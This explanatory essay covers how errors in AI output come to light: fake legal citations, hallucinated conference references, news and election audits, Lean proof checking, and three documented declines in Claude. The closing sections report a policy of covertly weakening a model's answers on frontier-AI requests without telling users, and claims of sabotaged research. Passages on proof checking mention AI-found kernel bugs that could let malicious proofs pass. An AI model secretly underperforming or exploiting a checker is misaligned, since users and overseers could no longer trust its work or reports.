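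The database does not record who found each fake, but individual cases give some idea. Opposing lawyers have the clearest motive, because an invented case can discredit the rest of a brief. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that they often flag invented cases, and that judges sometimes do. In a foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the plaintiff's lawyers spotted six invented cases in the defendant's opening brief. In reply, the defendant admitted "a serious error" but cited more cases that did not exist, and the total in the appeal reached 23.

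Opposing lawyers also miss fake citations, even with money at stake. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a woman who tripped on a loose brick in New York and sued the landowner and the city. While preparing for the appeal, the judges noticed that her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fake and misrepresented the law in citing ten others. Neither opposing lawyer had mentioned this. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but focused on the part about the city. Both defendants had already won in the lower court, which may have made their lawyers less inclined to check every citation.

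The invented cases in that brief may have helped expose the ten subtler errors, because a judge who cannot find one case has good reason to read the others closely. If models stopped inventing cases but misrepresented real ones more often, judges would lose that warning, and filings could get worse while looking more reliable.

Checking a citation is quick when the case exists, but establishing that a case does not exist takes longer because it might be in a commercial database that the searcher cannot use. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) explain in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without a lawyer usually have no access to these databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. When they file without checking, the opposing lawyers, the judge and the judge's clerks have to check instead. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises lawyers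 to check their opponents' citations as well as their own, but the client may have to pay for this even when every citation is real.

Software could take over some of the work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. With access to legal databases, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors and had an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines the hit rate *R* with precision *P*, the share of the checker's flags that are justified:

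$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These figures imply that about 41% of the checker's flags pointed to real errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Most real briefs contain far fewer, so a larger share of the flags would be false. The checker also found only 53% of wrong page references. It could still be useful for listing suspect citations if somebody had time to check them.

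Once a court rules on a fake case, other lawyers can easily find the ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) explains that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, now put a warning above any decision that discusses a fake case. When the judge in *Mata* attached an invented decision to his ruling as an example, both services at first added its full text to their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, but they corrected this within days. Since then, nearly 300 court decisions have cited *Mata*, but only one has cited the invented decision, as a warning.

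### Why the court record would not show a decline

Court records can show that a citation was false, but they are poor evidence of whether models are inventing more cases than before. To measure this, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of the default model in the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

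On this measure, ChatGPT became about 20 times better and then more than five times worse. The average test document had about 11 citations. If each citation had the same independent chance of being fake, the share of such documents with at least one fake would have risen from about 13% with the best GPT-4o release to 53% with GPT-5.1. Fakes probably cluster in some documents, so the real shares would be lower, but the change would still matter to anyone who filed these documents without checking the citations.

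A lawyer following the American court cases would instead have seen decisions involving lawyers rise from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026, according to Vaquill AI. The number rose between 2023 and 2024 even though the default model was getting much better, and the fifteenfold jump the next year was far larger than any change in the model's error rate. More lawyers were probably using AI, and more opponents and judges were probably looking for fakes. Courts also take months to rule on a filing, so the counts lag behind the errors.

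The record also cannot show which product was at fault, because in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the AI tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no fakes, or contained fakes that nobody challenged, so the number of cases cannot be turned into an error rate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found 2,203 cases in a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts are good evidence of a growing burden on courts, but they would look much the same whether or not the models were improving.

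### References that no reviewer looked up

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious conferences in AI research. After its 2025 meeting, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues examined 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 invented citations (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that these appeared in 51 papers, while Fortune (2026) reports at least 53. At least three reviewers had read each paper, and the conference had rejected three-quarters of submissions.

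Anyone can confirm with a quick search that a suspected reference is fake, but finding a fake without already suspecting it takes much longer, which helps explain why so many experts missed these errors. If each paper had 50 references, the accepted papers would contain about 242,000, of which some 100 were fake. If each reference took a minute to check, a reviewer checking them at random would find about one fake every 40 hours.

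A few spot checks would often miss the fake references in an affected paper. If two of its 50 references are fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one. Three reviewers who each do this independently have a 47% chance between them. If all three skip the check because they assume that references are the authors' responsibility, the chance is zero.

A conference reviewer also has little to gain from finding a fake reference, while a lawyer who finds one can use it to help win a case. Checking references takes time that the reviewer could spend on the experiments, which matter more to whether the paper is right. The NASA scientists who checked AI answers about their own papers also concentrated on the science and mostly ignored the references.

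GPTZero, where Shmatko and colleagues work, sells a tool that detects hallucinated citations, so it had something to gain. Its claims therefore deserve scrutiny, but readers can look up the references themselves. Software also made it practical to check nearly 5,000 papers. The company had earlier found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for another conference, ICLR 2026, when there was still time to act on them. A conference could run such a tool on every submission and ask authors to explain the references it flagged. This would still miss citations of real papers that do not support the claims attached to them.

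### Journalists and election testers

Courts and conferences mostly find errors in work that somebody has submitted for another purpose. In an audit, people ask a model a set of questions and grade every answer, including the ones that would never have caused a complaint. The result is an error rate, which cannot be calculated from a count of court cases.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest audits of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

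The 45% figure covers all significant issues, not only false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem, with a significant issue in 31% of answers. An answer can state a fact correctly but attribute it to the wrong broadcaster or cite a source that does not support it. At least 14% of the answers had no significant sourcing issue but had a significant issue of another kind.

The average also hides a large difference between products. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing issues. If one of the four developed a new fault in 20% of its answers, the overall rate would rise by at most five percentage points. To notice such a decline, an auditor would need to report each product separately.

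The journalists were well placed to judge the answers, especially those about their own stories, but their employers had a strong motive to look for errors and perhaps to grade strictly. Broadcasters lose readers and reputation when a chatbot gets their reporting wrong, and the EBU was using the results to press regulators to enforce existing laws. Strict grading matters less for measuring a decline, because worse answers will still get worse marks if the standard stays the same.

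The second round built on a smaller BBC study from February 2025, and the EBU and BBC reported progress in some areas. The two rounds are hard to compare because the second added many more countries and languages, and therefore many new graders. The EBU called continued independent monitoring essential and was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). Journalists are needed again for each new round because the right answer to a question about the news can change within a day.

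Answers about how to vote are easier to grade, because there is an official deadline, polling place or list of accepted documents. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on such questions before the American elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven gave the same number of answers, the other four were wrong about 7% or 8% of the time on average.

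Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers send questions to Claude from their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The objection is fair, since most voters use the website or the app. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the choice of interface does not explain much of Claude's error rate.

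The dispute also matters for detecting a decline. The same model can give different answers through different products, because companies add their own instructions, search tools and filters. Testers who use only the developer interface could report a fault that ordinary users never encounter, or miss one that affects everyone who uses the app.

Voters cannot easily do this checking. Someone who gets the wrong registration deadline may discover the mistake only when it is too late to vote, and then has no reason to ask again until the next election. The nonprofit could compare hundreds of answers with official information before the election and take the results to the companies. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

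### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians can use a computer to check every step of a proof, an option lawyers and journalists lack for their own work. This has become important as AI produces proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because one had a plus or minus sign wrong and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

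Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were withdrawn, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have read them all carefully in a day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for **Lean**, a programming language for writing mathematics explicitly enough for a computer to check, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

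A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A fairly small program called the **kernel** checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results already proved. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. It does not become less accurate over a long proof, and a persuasive style does not affect its result. By the measures used for human readers, its hit rate on faulty proofs should be very close to 100% and its false-alarm rate on complete, valid ones close to zero. None of the non-experts or specialists in the experiments came close to that performance.

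The kernel is still software, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs, and that Lean's developers had to publish two accounts of them in August 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, meaning they might exploit a bug to pass.

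The main protection is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how it was ready just in time for mathematicians to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which appeared in November 2026.

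### What still needs a mathematician

A kernel can show that a statement follows from its definitions. It cannot tell whether the statement is the one that the mathematician meant. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Here is a natural way to write it:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

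This statement looks right but is false, because ℕ includes zero in Lean. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

That mistake does little harm, because the kernel will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose somebody corrects the problem with zero but accidentally requires *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2. No such number exists, so the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would think Lean had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

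An expert in Lean would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but modern theorems can take far more code to state. The company Axiom recently had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. Just defining the things the theorem mentions takes about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is good evidence, but it would not reveal a wrong definition that left the theorem true.

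Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper does. Among 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company is sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs and will add more. But a hurried reader could easily assume that a paper's code covers its main theorem.

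Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found that many of the papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways, and that most are impenetrable. They have little doubt that another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, is correct, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. Mathematicians can therefore know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. They also want to learn from the proof about other problems, and a kernel cannot help with that.

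In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians do not *know* a result until they have studied the proof and been convinced by it. But mathematicians already take most of the theorems they use on trust, much as Hardwig described. With a Lean proof, they can at least rely on a test that anyone can repeat instead of on a referee's patience. They still have to trust whoever compared the formal statement with the paper.

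Repeating the test sometimes takes a lot of computing power, however. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He could check the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He was right to refuse to comment on the proof until he could check it, but few readers could have insisted on doing the same.

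If a model got worse at proving theorems, the decline would be unusually easy to detect, because more of its proofs would fail in Lean. The company that makes it would see this without asking mathematicians. If the model got worse at translating theorems faithfully into Lean, the pass rate might not change, or could even rise, since a weaker statement is often easier to prove. Mathematicians would notice this only if they kept reading the Lean statements.

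### More work than checkers can read

All these checks need people, and with AI, the amount of work to check has grown much faster than the number of people who can judge it. OpenAI's mathematical results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing on average. A specialist may need days or weeks to understand one, and most of the problems interest only a few specialists.

The pressure extends beyond OpenAI's release. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post most of their new papers on arXiv, a free website where moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. According to Times Higher Education, submissions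 still rose to 42,152 in October. A per-person limit does little if more people submit, and it also holds back careful researchers who have three good papers ready.

An example shows what happens to errors when the number of checkers stays the same. Suppose a field produces 20,000 papers a month, 5% of them have a serious error, and specialists have time to check 10,000 papers picked at random. For simplicity, assume they find every error in the papers they check.

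| | At first | Twice as many papers | Twice as many papers and twice the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Papers with a serious error | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Papers checked | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Errors found** | **500** | **500** | **1,000** |
| **Errors missed** | **500** | **1,500** | **3,000** |

In the second column, the number of errors found does not change, although three times as many get through. In the third, the specialists find twice as many errors and miss six times as many. They could still tell that the papers had got worse, because 10% of those they checked would have an error instead of 5%. A field can therefore have enough checkers to notice a decline long after it has too few to correct most of the errors. But this works only if the checkers choose papers at random and keep count. Specialists who check whatever looks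 suspicious, and report only the failures, learn much less.

Some of the most useful checking used to happen when people asked each other for help. On Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions, anyone can answer, vote on an answer or point out a mistake below it. The correction stays there for the next person with the same problem. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less, such as Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts.

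Many programmers presumably got a good answer from the chatbot and saved time. Those who got a bad one often found out quickly because their program crashed, but they found out in a private conversation. A programmer who corrects the chatbot there usually fixes only their own program, and the next person who asks may get the same wrong answer without seeing the correction. If a model's answers about a programming library get worse, a thousand programmers may each find a fault and take it for an isolated mistake, unless enough of them complain in public or the company looks for a pattern in their reports.

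## Three declines in Claude and how each came to light

In late summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, complaints about Claude led Anthropic to faults that its usual tests had not revealed. In June 2026 the company deliberately weakened some answers, and outsiders learned of it from a paragraph in a long safety document. Anthropic has published an account of each decline. Outsiders cannot check most of the figures, but some details are embarrassing enough that the company had little reason to invent them.

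### August and September 2025: three faults at once

Anthropic spreads requests to Claude across many servers, which use chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality of answers from each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some answers worse. The faults came from the servers and the software that runs the models, not from a change in training.

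On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming feature that would allow conversations of up to a million tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it shares work among servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-conversation servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

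About 30% of the people using Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads, writes and runs code for the user, had at least one message misrouted. This share is much higher than 0.8% because people send Claude Code many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The errors clustered within conversations. Once the wrong server had answered a message, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too, so some people had a whole conversation go badly while others had no trouble. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

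The other two faults affected how Claude chose its words. A language model picks each token at random, favouring those with higher probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers with Google chips, and they occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

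At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for selecting tokens. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Engineers expected the method to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, which would hardly matter, but under certain conditions it dropped the most probable token.

Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 94%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 2%. If the software drops Canberra, the model will write Sydney two times out of three and Melbourne otherwise. This mistake looks like an ordinary answer, unlike a stray Thai greeting. Anthropic does not report errors of exactly this kind. Dropping a token often does less harm than in this example, because many sentences can continue in several good ways.

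A workaround had hidden this fault in the approximate method for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most likely token sometimes vanished. In August 2025 they traced that problem to parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens as most likely. They corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. Without it, users began to receive the approximate method's mistakes.

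Engineers struggled to reproduce the fault because it came and went depending on which other operations the chip was running, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same cause. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there too as a precaution.

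### Why the 2025 faults took a month to find

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. By late August the reports were frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change in how servers shared work, but nobody immediately connected the two because the change had seemed ordinary. Engineers fixed the misrouting on 4 September, a month after it began, and extended the fix to all of Anthropic's own products by 16 September.

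*Model output quality* (2025), a running report on Anthropic's public status page, listed two faults on 9 September. In the same update, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the affected models. A full account of all three faults followed on 17 September.

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and gave the new version to a small group first. The tests did not show the decline users were describing. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program will miss a mistake that Claude corrects later, but a user watching the work may well be annoyed by it.

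The misrouting was also rare at first. If Anthropic had run 1,000 test questions through the system that served its users, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong as a result, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. In the worst hour, about 160 would have been misrouted, which would have been much easier to notice. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

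Privacy rules made the faults harder to trace. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protection is sensible, but it means engineers mostly see answers that someone already suspected. Users fooled by a plausible wrong answer had no reason to report it, so their conversations were among the hardest for engineers to examine.

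The complaints also seemed to contradict one another, because each fault affected different models and products at a different rate. One user might see Chinese characters, another might get poor code, and a third might find nothing wrong. Anthropic stated in both documents that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand, presumably in response to users who suspected that it did. By its account, users had correctly noticed that the answers got worse, even if they misjudged the cause.

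### March and April 2026: shorter reasoning and lost memory

The next wave of complaints mostly concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product, which also affected two related tools. The changes did not affect developers who sent requests directly to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic did not publish what share of requests each change affected.

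On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default "effort" in Claude Code from high to medium. This setting influences how much reasoning Claude writes before it acts, and more reasoning generally produces better work. But at high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company decided the trade-off was worth it.

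Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. They may have been satisfied, or they may have had little basis for choosing between two levels of effort because they could not judge code. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

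The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save computing. Claude Code keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can use it in later steps. Anthropic's servers hold a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that each new step takes less computing, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. Resuming the conversation then takes more computing. To reduce this, engineers decided that if a user had been away for more than an hour, Claude Code should delete the old reasoning once and then carry on normally.

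Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every step for the rest of the session. Suppose Claude works out that it must not change a certain file because another program depends on it, and then the user goes to lunch. When the user comes back, Claude still has a record of its edits but not its reason for leaving that file alone. It may work out the reason again and soon lose it again. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude could lose even its reasoning about that task.

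Users reported that Claude was forgetting things, repeating itself and choosing odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because a conversation with missing reasoning no longer matched its cached copy, so the servers had to reprocess more of it. Someone who knows nothing about programming could notice a usage limit running out early, even if they could not judge the code.

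Human and automated reviewers and several kinds of software tests had all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When they later gave two Claude models the faulty code and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

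On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To make it briefer, the company added a line to Claude's standing instructions in Claude Code. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality.

By then Anthropic was investigating the earlier complaints. Engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the length limit on 20 April, four days after introducing it. The drop on users' own tasks might have been larger or smaller than on this test, depending on what they asked Claude to do.

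### How users made their case in 2026

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first the problems did not appear in its staff's own use of Claude Code or in its tests. It says that users who sent feedback through the program or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online enabled it to find and fix them. A user who doesn't understand the code can still report that Claude starts repeating itself after a long break, which gives an engineer something to test, unlike a complaint that Claude feels stupid.

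InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and study it less beforehand, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her method doesn't require anyone to judge whether each answer is right, but it needs records from before the decline, and a change in the kind of work could produce a similar pattern. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, although the symptoms match the causes Anthropic gives.

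Users had a harder time noticing a decline when they were not watching Claude work. One person quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated process until three tasks later, when the faulty result has become the input to something else. The comment was about software, but an office that uses AI to sort documents and then summarise them could have the same problem.

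Users were also less reliable about causes than about symptoms. InfoQ reports that one user suspected Anthropic of deleting old reasoning to save money and using speed as an excuse. Another found that the instructions still contained the length limit Anthropic said it had removed, and wrote a script to counter its effects. The script improved the results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation that the limit had done harm. But the script also countered other habits, such as failing to reread source material, so it might have helped even if the limit had been harmless.

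Anthropic lost some trust because of the delay. According to InfoQ, some users felt "gaslit" by an early response that seemed to imply nothing was wrong. The company later promised that more of its staff would use the exact version the public uses, that it would run broad tests whenever it changed the standing instructions, and that it would introduce risky changes gradually.

### June 2026: limits that users could not see

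Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model yet for the general public, on 9 June 2026. The model had safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. If a safeguard detected a risky request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic used a different approach for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models.

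Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, preserves the original description from the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". The card named three possible methods:

- changing the user's request before the model processes it;
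- using steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters, which changes its behaviour without retraining all of it.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large, depending on their share of traffic. Assuming all the affected requests came from them, the limits would have affected 30% of their requests if they produced 0.1% of traffic, or 3% if they produced 1%.

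Anthropic soon revised the card. The current version, *System Card* (2026), describes a visible safeguard instead, but a later section confirms that the original safeguard changed Claude's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, which users might well have noticed. Anthropic says that because of these failures it monitored the model for signs of distress, and that the launched version did not increase those signs.

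### Whether anyone noticed the worse answers

The earliest reports came from people who had read the card. Someone posted a link to it on the discussion site Hacker News at 4:58 p.m., and by 5:50 a commenter had quoted the passage about hidden limits. Willison, writing that night, credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to it. On the day of release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published a critique in Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He also based his argument on the card and gave no example of a weakened answer.

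Press accounts disagree about this. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers noticed something odd and found Fable 5 quietly sending their requests to a lesser model. It adds that the documentation had not disclosed the restriction. But the original card did disclose the limits, and it stated that Fable 5 would *not* switch to another model. Engadget gives no example of an answer that made researchers suspicious.

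Two reports in Fortune trace the anger to the card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, writes that the anger began within hours of the release and centred on a single paragraph. Like Engadget, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, mistakenly describes the limits as a switch to a less capable model, which is how the replacement safeguard works.

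The evidence suggests that people discovered the policy by reading about it. Some researchers may also have received weaker answers and wondered why, but the early reports do not show this. Researchers had little time to notice because Anthropic announced a change of policy the next day, so the episode cannot show whether specialists would have detected the limits over several months.

Researchers would probably have found the limits difficult to notice. A researcher can see that a program crashes, but advice that makes a training run slightly less efficient looks much like ordinary advice that did not work out. To test a suspicion, they would have had to compare the model with an unrestricted version of it, and Anthropic offered that version, Mythos 5, only to selected partners.

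Figures for how often the safeguards intervened also vary, partly because they measure different things. The 0.03% was Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limits. In its launch announcement, which Interconnects quotes, the company also reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. That figure covers only the visible safeguards, and it counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests.

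Many people online were confident that the hidden limits affected far more than 0.03% of requests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. They may have been right, since the 0.03% was the company's own estimate. But they made these claims after learning about the policy, when any disappointing answer about AI research could look deliberate.

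### Why Anthropic hid the limits, and why it stopped

Anthropic had different reasons for limiting help with frontier AI and for hiding the limits. In the system card, it said it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, although it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break those terms. The company later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

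Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Someone whose request triggers a warning can reword it until the warning stops, so a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests and takes longer to build. Hiding the safeguard meant that Anthropic could keep it narrow, release the model sooner and interfere with fewer innocent requests.

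Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks it leaves out a larger harm. If the limits affect three requests in 10,000 but researchers worry about three in 100, they will distrust about a hundred answers for every one that Anthropic has weakened. He argues that openly sending ten times as many requests to Opus 4.8 would do less damage, because the affected users would know about the switch and still get a good model. This is persuasive for anyone who relies on answers they cannot easily check, because they can look elsewhere when they know an answer comes from a weaker model.

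Lambert made a more basic objection in Interconnects, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He saw the policy as a way of protecting Anthropic's lead. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, quoted by Willison, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. He thought AI would advance just as fast and Anthropic would have more power over it.

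Mowshowitz replies to some of the critics that every AI company restricts its models in ways users cannot see, since training itself discourages certain answers. That is true, but a model that never learned a skill is equally bad at it for everyone. The hidden limits depended on what the user seemed to be doing, so two people could get different amounts of help from what appeared to be the same model. A researcher could not have told from published test scores how much help they were getting.

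On 10 June, Anthropic told journalists that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restrictions on frontier AI development but made them visible by passing restricted requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a text version of the revised card, Opus answers these requests in the website and apps, and a notice tells the user which model responded. Developers who send requests directly to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to switch to Opus automatically.

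A company spokesperson warned Sharon Goldman that with the visible safeguard, users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that trigger it, while Anthropic improved the system. But users can report a false positive, because the notice shows them that the safeguard was triggered. Under the original policy, an innocent researcher who received a weakened answer would not have known there was anything to report.

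### Suspicion after the reversal

The hidden limits were still affecting how people judged Claude five months later. In late November 2026, the engineer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage" (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). He had set up his system to send Claude's tasks to two other models, Astra and Neon, instead. Many Reddit users reported similar experiences, and some shared screenshots of the old system card.

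Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company does not weaken answers about AI research when users ask for them. He added that it had limited some research skills while training Fable 5.2, including writing kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. The model was about as capable as Opus 5.5 at those tasks. Users who found Fable 5.2 disappointing at such work could therefore have noticed a real limit in its ability and mistaken it for sabotage.

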